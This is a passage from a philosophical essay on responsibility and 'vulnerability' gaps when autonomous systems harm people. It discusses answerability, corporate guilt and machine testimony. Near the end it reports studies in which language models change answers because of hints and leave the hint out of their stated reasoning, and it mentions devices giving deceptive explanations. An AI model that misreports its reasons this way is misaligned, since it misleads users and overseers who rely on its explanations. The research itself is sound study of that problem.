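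Gogoshin also retells a story about Toyota from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early years, according to Waller, the company blamed and fired individual workers for mistakes. Workers hid small problems until they became large ones, and the cars were notorious for defects. Toyota then began to treat reported problems as useful information, look for their deeper causes and welcome workers' advice, and it became known for quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change.

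The story suggests that ending blame helped, but Toyota changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from that. It is also better evidence against blame than against answerability, because workers still had to report defects and help explain them. They were more willing to do so when they could not lose their jobs for it. The robot dog's engineer would probably also speak more freely to the parents if her employer promised not to fire her for what she said.

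This is awkward for Vallor and Vierkant, who think that indignation and remorse supply much of the motivation to improve. They could accept that some blame does harm, since they require blame to be justified, well directed and well communicated. But a frightened engineer may learn less from the parents' anger than from their account of what happened, and how much anger helps is an empirical question.

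A manufacturer that receives many complaints may become very good at sending prompt, sympathetic letters without making its toys any safer. Assessing whether the practice has improved the company therefore means looking at what the company did before anyone complained, such as whether it tested its next toy with running children.

### Reliable machines

If only better conduct mattered, engineers could try to improve the machine's behaviour and leave its makers' feelings alone. Gogoshin took a similar view in an earlier paper, from 2021. She argued that an artificial system can count as a responsible agent and a member of the moral community if it has "the capacity to reliably behave according to moral norms" (quoted in Vallor and Vierkant). It does not need to feel guilt or respond to resentment, and engineers have plausible methods for making its behaviour reliable.

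Vallor and Vierkant reply that the practice aims to develop moral agents as well as to improve behaviour. In an example they borrow from Per-Erik Milam, people might steer an asteroid away from the Earth, but nobody would then call the asteroid responsible. An engineer who makes the robot dog slow down near children acts on her own understanding of why it matters not to hurt them. The dog moves more safely, but it has not acquired a skill that it maintains by understanding other people's complaints.

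This reply is more convincing for the robot dog than for current AI systems that use language, because many of them can explain why a frail grandfather needs as much care as a child. Vallor and Vierkant would say that such a system still has no access of its own to concern, trust or vulnerability. Even if they are wrong, a system's reliability would not settle what anyone owes the boy. A robot dog that ran safely past a million children and injured one would have an excellent record, but his parents could still ask why it hit him and whether it might happen again.

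By 2024 Gogoshin was assuming that AI systems cannot be responsible in the traditional sense, and she put more weight on the people behind them and their aims. This view leaves people to answer for what the systems do, and it is compatible with wanting machines to be reliable.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

Someone can acquire a duty by agreeing to it. A person who promises to drive a friend to hospital must then do so, although she had no such duty before. Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm by AI in a similar way. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is a gap, so that nobody is yet answerable for the gallop. If the engineer then writes to the parents that she will answer for it, she becomes obliged to explain what happened and to find out how the boy is recovering. She may also have to apologise and help prevent another accident.

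Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's harsher 2015 proposal, as Gogoshin describes it, was that a senior military officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, even with no other causal link to it. She would then be liable to blame and punishment. Kiener objects that agreeing to be blamed cannot make blame fitting. If the officer was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it, and if she was not, her agreement does not put her at fault.

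Answerability avoids this problem because a person can owe an explanation without being at fault. A hospital could even make it a condition of a doctor's job that she answer to patients for errors by its diagnostic program, however they arise. This would be strict answerability, the counterpart of strict liability in Duff's work. It would be easier to justify than strict liability because she would not be punished for a blameless error.

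Kiener's main argument is that injured people have an interest in being owed an answer, beyond their interest in receiving one. Suppose an employee telephones the parents every week to ask about their son. If she is only being kind, she can stop whenever she likes. If she has made herself answerable, they can insist that she continue, or tell her that they would rather be left alone. That gives them some control over what happens after the injury. The engineer can also benefit from being able to offer them this, as friends benefit from being able to make each other promises.

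Stepping forward is usually voluntary, so it may not happen. If everyone who worked on the robot dog stays silent, the parents have nobody to ask, and Kiener accepts that his proposal may only narrow the gap. He adds that stepping forward can be obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully. But if the engineer has to make herself answerable to the parents, she seems to owe them something before she does so.

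Kiener's later claim that there are too many answerable people makes this less of a problem. The engineer, her manager and the company might all owe the parents an answer already. Her letter would then create no new responsibility, but the parents would know from it whom to ask first. Vallor and Vierkant complain that Kiener's proposal does not fully explain why it matters who takes responsibility. His requirement that the person was involved in developing or using the system partly explains why.

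*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies a related idea to medicine. Danaher calls it responsibilisation when someone facing a tragic choice accepts the decision as her own and lives with the consequences. The paper extends this to choices made under uncertainty that nobody can remove, such as a radiologist's decision to defer to an AI system. Unlike the engineer, the radiologist can take responsibility before any patient is harmed, and knowing she will have to answer may affect how readily she defers.

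### Moral entanglement

Parents usually expect other parents to take responsibility for what their children do, without waiting for an announcement. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at a family dinner. The child's parents did not pour it, but they should apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded their son, as a stranger might, we would think they had not understood something about being parents.

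Goetze explains this by moral entanglement, a relationship in which it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents have shaped their son's character, but he also acts for himself. Owners are similarly entangled with their dogs, and employees with their companies. People entangled with the source of a harm have reason to do some of what they would have to do if the harm were their own fault. Strong entanglements create obligations, while weak ones create only reasons that other considerations can outweigh. Goetze thinks the strength of an entanglement depends on how central the connection is to a person's identity, which is why it seems worse for parents to ignore what their child did than for citizens to ignore what their country did.

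An engineer is entangled with a learning system because she chooses its training data, sets what it is rewarded for and decides when it has learned enough. Goetze applies this idea to weapons, using a story from Paul Scharre, who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. A small girl spotted the team and radioed its position to the Taliban. She would have counted as a combatant under the law, but Scharre says nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Goetze asks who should answer if autonomous drones had been there instead and had killed her.

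For Goetze, the drones' engineers, the officers who ordered the mission and the politicians who approved the weapons would all be entangled with the killing, though perhaps none of them would be to blame. They might owe her family an apology, an explanation and compensation. The engineers might also have to change the drones or give up military work. Goetze thinks this improves on strict liability, which can make somebody pay but leaves open how others should regard that person. Goetze's account also allows engineers to take some credit when a system does good, as the owner of a heroic dog might.

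The appeal to identity is the least convincing part. Suppose two engineers did the same work on the drones, but she thinks of herself as an engineer above all and he sees the job as a way to fund his sailing. If the strength of the connection depends on what matters to each of them, he owes the girl's family less than she does, and he could avoid answering for his work by caring less about it. Parents cannot excuse themselves by saying that parenthood matters little to them. A better measure of the connection would be the role a person occupies and how much she shaped the system. Goetze moves in this direction by also appealing to the professional role of engineers, who are often best placed to foresee and correct harm.

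### Relationships and trustworthiness

In *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025), Conradie and Nagel argue from relationships and trustworthiness. Elinor Mason, as Gogoshin summarises her, argues that a relationship can give someone a reason to take responsibility. She is concerned with biases that people do not fully control. For example, a man might talk over women at dinner without noticing. When a friend points it out, he could truthfully say that he had no idea, but if he always relied on that excuse he would be a poor friend. If he values the friendship, he has a reason to take responsibility for what he did, though Mason does not think he has a duty to.

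The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that uses a diagnostic program. If the hospital responded to each mistaken diagnosis by saying, truthfully, that nobody could have predicted it, patients would have little reason to rely on the hospital, because they cannot predict the program's mistakes either. To deserve their trust, the hospital must be ready to deal with errors it did not foresee. It has this reason to take responsibility even before anyone is harmed, and the reason does not depend on how any engineer thinks of herself.

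Relationships are a less obvious reason to take responsibility when the people harmed are strangers. A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi may never have used the company's services, and the company may not care what she thinks of it. If it had to take responsibility only for the sake of relationships it valued, it could ignore her. A better version of the argument is that by putting its taxis on public roads, the company makes everyone there rely on it, whether they want to or not, so it should be trustworthy towards the cyclist even if it does not value her good opinion.

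### A stranger and a junior employee

These accounts should not make it too easy to take responsibility. Suppose a retired teacher who has never owned or worked on a robot reads about the injury in a newspaper and writes to the boy's parents to take responsibility. Kiener's proposal excludes him because he was not involved, and Kiener notes that such an offer could insult the family or distract attention from the people who ought to answer. The teacher is also not entangled with the dog, and he has no relationship with the parents that would give him a reason to answer for the injury. Only agency cultivation has trouble excluding him, because writing the letter might make him more thoughtful. Vallor and Vierkant must therefore rely on their condition that the harm implicates the person's own agency.

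A chief executive who joined the manufacturer after the accident is a harder case. She had no more to do with the collision than the teacher did, but the parents might rather hear from her than from the engineer. She can answer them because she speaks for the company that made the dog and can have the design changed. If she resigned the next day, the company would still have to keep any promise she made on its behalf.

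Now suppose the manufacturer tells Priya, who joined its call centre last week, to telephone the parents and apologise. She doesn't know why the dog galloped, and nobody will tell her what the company plans to do. Kiener could say that she has not taken responsibility at all, since she was not involved in making the dog and is only following an instruction. A promise made under pressure is a poor guide to what someone owes, and an apology made on instruction seems to be a poor guide too.

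Goetze allows that an employee may have reason to apologise for harm her company caused, even if she had no direct part in it. Priya's connection is weak after a week, so on this account she has at most a slight reason to apologise, and her manager should not order her to. Gogoshin also urges caution because making amends is harder for people with little money or power, and Waller warns that blaming people for what they cannot control often leaves them helpless and apathetic.

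Vallor and Vierkant describe someone in much the same position, an airline desk agent facing stranded passengers. She cannot find their bags, put them on another flight, or ring anyone who could. The passengers know it would be unfair to be angry with her. Vallor and Vierkant think she suffers a moral injury too, because the situation calls for her to act responsibly and she has no means of doing so. Making her apologise more often would not help her become more responsible.

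Priya's call could still do some good. She could listen to the parents and write down what they say. If someone with the authority to apologise for the company has decided that it is sorry, she could truthfully tell them so. But if they ask whether the company will limit the dog's speed, she will need to put them through to someone who can decide. Vallor and Vierkant fear that many organisations have no such person, and they regard this as the main obstacle to their solution.

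## The vulnerability gap: when no one is exposed to the harmed person's response

Suppose the robot dog's manufacturer does have someone who can limit the dog's speed. Martin runs product safety. He understands the dog as well as anyone does and decides what happens to the design, but he never speaks to customers and has never had to face anyone the dog has hurt. The parents shout at Priya, who can change nothing, and Martin reads a one-line summary of the call at the end of the month.

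Vallor and Vierkant use the term "vulnerability gap" for cases where nobody the affected person trusted to take care is exposed to that person's response. They think this gap is a more important problem with autonomous systems than missing knowledge and control, which they consider a distraction from it. Vierkant put the point more bluntly in the title of a 2024 conference talk, *Why the vulnerability gap is the real challenge to responsible AI*.

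Their argument has three premises:

1. Holding people responsible works because both sides of the exchange can be hurt.
2. Machines cannot be hurt in this way.
3. The people behind a machine can be, but the way organisations divide their work usually shields them.
4. So the exchange often fails when an autonomous system harms someone, even if the people behind the system have as much knowledge and control as people usually have.

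The first premise is the least obvious. A person who has suffered harm is clearly vulnerable, but so is the person who caused it, because she may face anger, feel ashamed or lose the company of people she values. Vallor and Vierkant think this risk makes people careful with their power over others and gives the two sides a reason to settle on consequences both can accept. A machine has nothing to lose in such a settlement, and Martin or his employer has arranged his work so that he has very little to lose either.

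### Three wrong diagnoses

Vallor and Vierkant support the argument with three versions of a medical error. In the first, a clinician misdiagnoses a patient, who is left permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, the clinician does not know why she took the symptoms for a different disease. She could make up a reason, but she would have little confidence in it. Still, she and the patient both know that she is the one who must answer, even if her answer is that nobody could have done better. The patient's pain may also change how she works, and she might, for example, check her guesses with a colleague more often.

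In the second version, the patient uploads test results and an autonomous system returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional evaluates the system by periodically checking a sample of its results, but neither she nor the software engineers and data scientists on her team ever meet patients. The patient does not know whom to ask, and the evaluator has no clear reason to think the patient should ask her rather than the person who built the model.

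The third version also has a system, but one medic invented it, built it and is the only person who deploys it. She may have no idea why it made the mistake. Vallor and Vierkant think it is obvious that she must still answer to the patient.

| Case | Can anyone explain the error? | Who does the work? | Is it clear who must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | No | One person | Yes |
| Evaluator | Probably not | A team | No |
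| Medic who built the system | Perhaps not | One person | Yes |

If nobody can explain the error in any of the three cases, a lack of explanation cannot be what leaves the second patient with no one to ask. The cases do less to rule out a lack of control, because the medic who built the system could have tested it for longer or decided not to use it, whereas the evaluator could do neither on her own. Someone who thinks responsibility comes from choosing to use an unpredictable machine would expect the same three verdicts.

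The third case also changes two things at once, because the medic works alone and has a patient who relies on her. To separate them, suppose a lone developer sells a diagnostic app under her own name and never meets the people who use it. A patient it misdiagnoses would still know whom to write to, and it seems clear that the developer should reply. Now suppose thirty people run the system, but one doctor on the team meets every patient beforehand and promises to deal with any mistakes. A patient misdiagnosed by this system would also have someone to ask. So the number of people involved seems to matter less than whether the patient can reach someone who has taken charge of her case.

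*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to either the problem of many hands or the older question of whether groups can be responsible. Vallor and Vierkant partly agree, saying that the second case illustrates the problem of many hands and that bureaucracies and corporations had vulnerability gaps long before AI. But solving the problem of many hands may not close the vulnerability gap. Even if an inquiry established exactly what each of the thirty people contributed to the wrong diagnosis, without the doctor the patient might still have nobody who had undertaken to look after her or who would ever hear from her.

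The second patient may also find it harder to understand what happened to her. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that people make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their feelings as they learn more about whoever caused it. The first patient might be furious with the clinician, then soften on seeing how shaken she is, or grow angrier if she shrugs. The second patient has no one whose reaction could change her anger in this way. The paper calls this a hermeneutic harm, a harm to someone's ability to interpret her own experience. It adds to the original injury and can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real.

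### Exposed but powerless

Martin has power over the robot dog but is not exposed to the parents. The airline desk agent, whom Vallor and Vierkant call an "organic display screen", has to face stranded passengers with little power to help them. They say that ten years earlier she could have rung the operations department, argued a passenger's case and offered him a choice of flights. Now a program may choose his flight, and she can only tell him what he already knows or direct him to an app.

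Her case differs from what Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for what a machine did but find no suitable target. The passengers have a person in front of them, and their anger hurts her, but it has no useful effect because she did not strand them and cannot stop the airline from stranding others. Whoever closes a vulnerability gap therefore needs some power over what happened or what happens next, as well as exposure to the people affected.

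Automation only partly explains her position. The airline could let a program choose the flights and still give her a number to call, answered by someone with the authority to overrule the program. It has chosen not to, perhaps because staff who can make exceptions are expensive.

Vallor and Vierkant think AI adds something worse, which they call agency disintegration. In a large organisation, many people each make part of a decision, but with AI, nobody may decide some parts of what used to be a single purposeful act. They give the example of someone who asks an image generator for a sad turkey riding a bicycle on a pointillistic moon, then picks one of the results and touches it up. A painter would have chosen the composition and technique for her own reasons, whereas the program determines them without any purpose. If the judges of an art contest then use an algorithm to draw up their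 shortlist, nobody has decided against most of the losing entries either. Vallor and Vierkant compare these accumulating effects to a toxin that becomes more concentrated higher up the food chain.

Vallor and Vierkant say that the person who typed the request still meets the traditional conditions for responsibility, since she knows what she asked for and controls what she does with the picture. Yet she may feel no shame about its debt to other artists, although she would be ashamed to be caught copying a colleague's work. This is a doubtful example of a problem unrelated to knowledge, because she usually doesn't know whose work the program drew on, and that might explain her lack of shame. One could test this by showing her the painting that her picture resembles. If she were embarrassed, the problem was her lack of knowledge. If she replied that the software did it, Vallor and Vierkant's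 diagnosis would look more plausible. They report similar replies from online arguments about AI art, but the people who take part in those arguments may not be typical.

### Can a company be hurt?

When people harmed by a system cannot reach those behind it, they may turn on the company. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes this happening in New Orleans, where he was living when BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. People were furious with BP but could not find it, and many boycotted BP petrol stations. BP had sold the stations years earlier, so the boycott hurt independent owners who had nothing to do with the spill.

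In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) are more hopeful about companies, arguing that a company can have its own equivalents of guilt and indignation, separate from the feelings of its staff. Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer committed to making a profit and to protecting the environment. If the two conflict, its directors may vote to drop the environmental commitment even though each of them cares about the environment, because they reason from Acme's priorities and not their own. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the resulting commitments belong to Acme. They add that if a company can have equivalents of beliefs and desires in this way, it can have equivalents of guilt too.

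To show this, Björnsson and Hess list what guilt involves. A guilty person believes that she is to blame and keeps returning to what she did. She accepts harsh treatment, compensates the people she wronged and changes her ways. She does at least some of this because she thinks it is called for, not only for its effect on others. The robot dog's manufacturer could do much the same. It could record that it wronged the child, keep his injury on the board's agenda, sit through his parents' criticism, pay for his treatment and change its tests. Björnsson and Hess think painful feelings add nothing further to what makes someone a moral agent.

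Motive is the hardest item on the list to check. A manufacturer that did all this only to protect its sales would look the same from outside, at least until doing right by the child cost more than it saved.

Shoemaker grants that guilt may have a corporate equivalent but denies that remorse does. By remorse he means the painful recognition of what one did from the point of view of the person one hurt. He cites psychological research in which sincere remorse predicted forgiveness better than anything else, and he suggests that people value apologies and compensation mainly as signs of it. If angry blame is a demand for remorse, it makes no sense to direct it at something that cannot feel any. Shoemaker has in mind cases where no individual, such as a negligent chief executive, deserves the blame.

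Some philosophers reply that blame is a form of protest, which can be justified even if it does not move its target. An enslaved man who blames the slaveholder is right to do so even if the slaveholder only laughs. Shoemaker thinks this describes only some blame, and that people can also protest without blaming anyone. He gives the example of Sister Helen Prejean's candlelight vigil outside a prison before an execution. In any case, protest would not close the vulnerability gap, because the parents could rightly protest against the manufacturer for years without moving anyone there.

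Corporate guilt might do more. If the point of holding others responsible is to make them more responsive to moral reasons, a manufacturer that reliably changed its conduct whenever a toy hurt someone would achieve that without remorse. Vallor and Vierkant seem to anticipate this. They say that moral exchanges between vulnerable people would be valuable even if something else could improve conduct, because they shape people's self-understanding and sustain trust, care and solidarity. This defence is plausible, but it differs from the one based on agency cultivation, and they only sketch it.

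Another, simpler reply to Shoemaker's objection is that the manufacturer does not have to feel remorse if Martin can. Martin has the usual human capacities, and the obstacle is that nobody puts the call through to him.

### Fines, licences and good character

A person can have a lot at stake without feeling much. Vallor and Vierkant include reputation, financial security and professional status among the things the clinician in the first case stands to lose. The law could put some of the same things at risk for the people behind an autonomous system.

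Fines on companies do a poor job of exposing decision-makers to the response of the people harmed. BP's criminal and civil payments came to more than $42 billion, but a company can pay without any of its decision-makers having to hear from the families of the dead. Reputation works better if the people at risk are also the customers. The patient in the second case may not have chosen the diagnostic system. If a hospital bought it, the supplier has to worry much more about the hospital's opinion than about hers.

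Professional licensing is more promising. If the evaluator needed a licence to do her job and could lose it for careless work, she would have nearly as much at stake as the clinician and would probably check the system's results more thoroughly. But she would answer to a licensing board, which would look at her procedures and the error rate. The patient might tell her about something that neither of these reveals, such as cancelling a follow-up appointment because the report sounded so certain. If the board also required the evaluator to meet patients after serious errors, licensing would nearly close the gap.

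Another proposal, made by the philosopher Mandi Astola in 2022, is that groups should develop virtues. She would look for ways to give a group a stable character that makes wrongdoing less likely, rather than ways to blame it for what it has done. Vallor and Vierkant raise two objections. First, Astola thinks a virtuous group needs a shared identity, but an autonomous system is usually the work of several organisations that don't have one. Second, the members of a virtuous group might still be as helpless as the desk agent, able to say only that they are very sorry and hope to do better.

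The second objection rests on too weak an idea of virtue. An airline that left its staff so helpless would hardly have a good character, at least if answerability is a virtue. The first objection is more serious, because a considerate airline may depend on a software supplier that ignores its calls. But the airline could refuse to buy from suppliers that will not help it answer its passengers, which requires only the airline to have a good character.

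All these proposals try to give someone more to lose, and this can backfire, as in Waller's story about Toyota. A clinician who fears a lawsuit may follow her lawyer's advice and say nothing, which leaves the patient worse off than if the clinician had felt safe enough to talk. An employer could reduce this risk by guaranteeing that the evaluator will not lose her job over an honest mistake, while still asking her to listen to the patient's anger.

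A bad employer might appoint one junior evaluator to receive every complaint and claim that a person now answers for the system. She would be exposed to the patients' responses, but mainly so that she would face their anger instead of the people who could have prevented the error.

### Blaming the machine

A machine can also be a scapegoat. Danaher warned that if people badly want someone to blame and nobody deserves it, they may blame the wrong person, or companies may encourage them to blame the machine. Philosophers have often assumed that the public would find it absurd to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested that assumption in the United States, Japan and Germany.

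The researchers recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. All of them read about a war in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Participants read, at random, that the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. Separate questions covered causal and moral responsibility so that participants would not confuse the two.

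Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or a machine was flying. They held the human pilot more morally responsible than the machine, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they still held the machine partly responsible, with an average rating above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan.

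By contrast, participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. The average rating for pilot and general together hardly differed between the two stories. It looks as though participants divided a fairly fixed amount of responsibility, giving the general some of what they would otherwise have given Woods.

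Kneer and Christen stress the danger that people will excuse humans who work with machines. They even write that participants partly excused those higher up the chain of command for this reason, which is hard to reconcile with their own results for the general. It would be more accurate to say that the general who sent the machine still received less blame than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself. They also cite an earlier experiment in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

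The study is good evidence that many people will call a machine morally responsible when a researcher asks them to rate it, but it is less clear what they mean by this. The study used only one story, and its description of EMEX2 as making its own decisions may have encouraged participants to treat it like a person. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may attribute intentions to machines as a convenient shortcut, without believing the machines have them. The participants were also onlookers, and someone who was harmed, such as a soldier's widow, might rate EMEX2 5 out of 7 for moral responsibility and still not want to hear from it.

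Vallor and Vierkant think blaming the machine would be a mistake even if it were satisfying, because the machine would learn nothing from the widow's grief and the people who deployed it might never hear of it. Weir-McAndrew's *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral project they supervise, describes a related danger called technomoral alienation, in which people become estranged from the human origins of technological harm and social trust breaks down. Kneer and Christen's results offer mixed support for this fear, since their participants held the machine responsible but remained aware of who had sent it.

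### Answering for a machine as a commander does

Vallor and Vierkant admit that their diagnosis is more precise than their remedy. Vallor returned to the problem with Fabio Tollon in "Entangling Ourselves with AI: Affirmative Responsibility and the Cultivation of Responsible Agency", a 2026 chapter in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli in the same book, the chapter argues that worries about responsibility gaps are overblown, and that a person can be vicariously responsible for what an AI system does, as a commander can be for the conduct of her soldiers. Tollon has continued this work in talks on what he calls entangled answerability, including one in Edinburgh in July 2026 about taking responsibility in the absence of fault.

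Vicarious responsibility could close the vulnerability gap, though this might seem to contradict the earlier paper. Such responsibility gives the harmed person someone to address who need not have foreseen what the machine would do. Most of Kneer and Christen's participants would probably find the idea natural, given how they judged General Smith.

The comparison with a commander is imperfect, however. Soldiers can answer for themselves, so a commander shares the burden of answering with them, whereas whoever commands a machine has to carry all of it. Commanders can also be very remote from the people harmed. General Smith is unlikely ever to meet the families of the soldiers who were trying to surrender.

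The manufacturer could make Martin vicariously responsible for every robot dog it sells. The parents would then know his name, and he could change the design. But he would be just as shielded from their response as before unless he also had to take their calls.

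## Whether a machine can answer for itself

The manufacturer could fit the robot dog with a speaker and a language model, so that the parents could ask the dog why it galloped instead of speaking to Martin. The dog would be available at any hour and would never lose its temper, and its records might contain more about the gallop than Martin could tell them. The parents would get an explanation and perhaps an apology, but probably not from anyone who owed them an answer.

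### Technological answerability

Tigard recommends exploring machines of roughly this kind. He defines technological answerability as "the capacity to recognize human demands for answers and to respond accordingly". He means devices that people use directly and often, such as robotic assistants and personal AI programs. He accepts that machines lack the full agency that human answerability requires. But people use their devices every day and rarely meet the engineers, so he wants some of the exchange to take place with the device itself.

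Tigard's argument starts from the severance problem, which Danaher set out in a 2019 book:

1. To live flourishing and meaningful lives, people need a significant connection between their own actions and the course of events, both in their lives and in their surroundings.
2. Widespread automation severs that connection.
3. So widespread automation makes it harder for people to live such lives.

Danaher was thinking largely of achievements, such as finishing a marathon. Tigard thinks technology also cuts smaller, everyday connections. In one of his examples, an elderly woman's lights dim and she asks her robotic assistant why. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. Tigard thinks such an answer would help her stay connected to what happens around her.

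It would help her understand her home. But Danaher's first premise is about what people do, and she has still only asked a question. To go on reading, she needs to be able to turn the lights back up. Tigard hopes that devices will also adapt to their users' preferences, which seems at least as important to his argument as the answers.

Tigard distinguishes answers from technical explanations, which even a system's developers may be unable to give. If someone asks a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Because I need to breathe" is accurate but unhelpful. "Sorry, I have a cold" is a better answer. Similarly, a listener who asks a music app why it played an unfamiliar band doesn't want a description of a neural network. Tigard imagines the app replying that she has liked similar music, or that the record label paid to reach listeners like her.

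Tigard does not claim that anyone must build such devices, and he presents them as one remedy among several, along with occasionally switching devices off. How satisfying their answers are will depend on the user, the device and the setting. He also acknowledges that a device that is better at answering may also be better at deceiving, and could leave people understanding less and deciding less for themselves.

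In the music app case, for example, if the label's payment was the real cause, the company has a commercial reason to make the app mention the listener's taste instead. Tigard suggests keeping machines' responses discernibly different from human ones. That would stop the listener from mistaking the app for a person, but she could still believe a false reason.

### A care robot that tells secrets

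Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, goes further than Tigard and argues that some machines are already answerable in a limited sense. He bases this on seven premises, which he offers as a framework for analysing answerability and not as a proof:

- **P1:** An actor is answerable if others are justified in demanding an explanation for what it did and what resulted.
- **P2:** The demand is justified if the action or its outcome affects other people's interests.
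- **P3:** It is also justified if there are other good reasons for it.
- **P4:** The explanation concerns the actor's own reasons.
- **P5:** Those reasons are different from an objective account of how the actor contributed to the outcome.
- **P6:** How far the actor is accountable, and so open to serious praise or blame, depends on the moral quality of its explanation.
- **P7:** The explanation may lead others not to hold the actor accountable at all.

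Kropf tests these premises with a case set in a care home. Carry, a resident, entertains a group with stories that another resident, Tom, told her in confidence. Tom is hurt and can clearly demand an explanation. The next day a care robot called NAO discloses his private information in much the same way. Kropf argues that this affects Tom's interests just as much, and that nothing in P2 or P3 restricts the demand to human beings.

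Kropf also denies that answerability requires an intention. Suppose a robot bumps into Ben, a nurse, who bumps into Eva, making her spill hot coffee on herself. Eva did not see the robot, so she may reasonably ask Ben what happened. The example shows that a person can owe an explanation for something he did not intend. But Ben can understand why Eva is asking and can care that he hurt her, so the example doesn't show that something incapable of intending anything can owe an explanation.

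P2 on its own would also include too much. A branch that falls on Tom affects his interests, but nobody can demand an explanation from a branch. Kropf excludes the branch by requiring that someone can meaningfully address the demand to the actor. NAO passes this test because it can respond. A ticket machine with a help button might pass too, but few people would say it owes passengers anything.

For P6, Kropf asks whether the explanation is sincere and whether it reflects acceptable moral standards. He thinks NAO can meet the second requirement, because its designers have given it priorities that distinguish helping from harming. NAO's output might be sincere in the minimal sense that it reliably reflects the processes that guide its actions, but the robot lacks the capacity for reflection and moral commitment that fuller sincerity needs. Kropf concludes that care robots are answerable but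 not accountable, meaning that it makes sense to demand an explanation from them but not to blame or punish them.

One of the replies he suggests for NAO is "I didn't mean to make you angry." This is a poor choice for an account that values truthfulness, because it implies that NAO could have meant to. Tom would learn more if NAO told him that its settings had not marked his stories as private. He could then ask the staff to change the settings and to explain why they had let a robot with those settings lead a discussion.

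Kropf resists passing the whole demand on to the designers, because that would ignore what the robot contributed. This is a good reason to check NAO's records. But if the care home replaced NAO the next morning, it would still owe Tom an explanation and an assurance that the new robot would keep his secrets. So the duty to answer cannot have belonged to NAO alone, and it is hard to see what part of it would have disappeared with the robot.

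### Words that nobody stands behind

Kropf's position depends on a machine being able to give reasons even though nobody can hold it responsible. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that this is possible. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an action. Someone who tells her neighbours that the house is on fire commits herself to defending the claim if they challenge her, and to acting as though it were true. If a two-year-old says the house is on fire but shows no sign of leaving, he has not really understood what he said.

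If asserting is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and machines cannot be responsible for their actions, then machines cannot assert anything, and their output is not testimony. Sparrow and Flenady compare it to the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which has learned to produce the words "That is red" whenever it sees something red. People can learn from a reliable parrot that something red is nearby, as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer. But they rely on their own judgment that the parrot is reliable, and if the parrot is wrong, they cannot complain that it misled them.

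A machine's output can support a belief only if a person vouches for it. That person needs some way to check that the machine works, and other people need reason to trust her judgment. If someone challenges her, she cannot reply only that the machine said so, because that excuses her belief but does not justify it. Sparrow and Flenady call the problem a testimony gap, since it may be unjust to make somebody vouch for output that she cannot check. They think societies can hide the gap but never close it.

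Newer machines have weakened part of this argument. Sparrow and Flenady observed that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. Driverless taxis do stop at red lights, and AI agents now act on what they write, so it is harder to claim that machines merely label things as the parrot does. The part about responsibility does not depend on this, but it may be too strict. A four-year-old who tells her mother that the dog ran at her brother is hardly responsible for the quality of her evidence, yet her mother would treat it as testimony. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the girl is learning to take responsibility for what she says, partly because adults correct her when she makes things up.

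Even if machines can testify in some weaker sense, the parents have good reason to want a person to vouch for the dog's account of the gallop. If the account proved false, they could ask Martin why he had let the dog give it.

### Do stated reasons match what happened?

Martin should vouch for the dog's answers only if he knows how often its stated reasons match what caused its behaviour. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches in this way. They usually cannot observe a language model's real reasons directly, so they change something in the question and check whether the explanation fits the model's new answer.

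In a common version of the test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question and then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

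Young also used a keyword search, in which about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers acknowledged the hint. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, though the final answers may simply leave out a lot. Either way, somebody who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair if the question is whether the steps a model wrote down contributed to its answer, but it is less comforting to someone who is owed an explanation. A patient can reasonably complain if a doctor gives three true reasons for prescribing a drug but omits that the manufacturer recommended it to the doctor over lunch.

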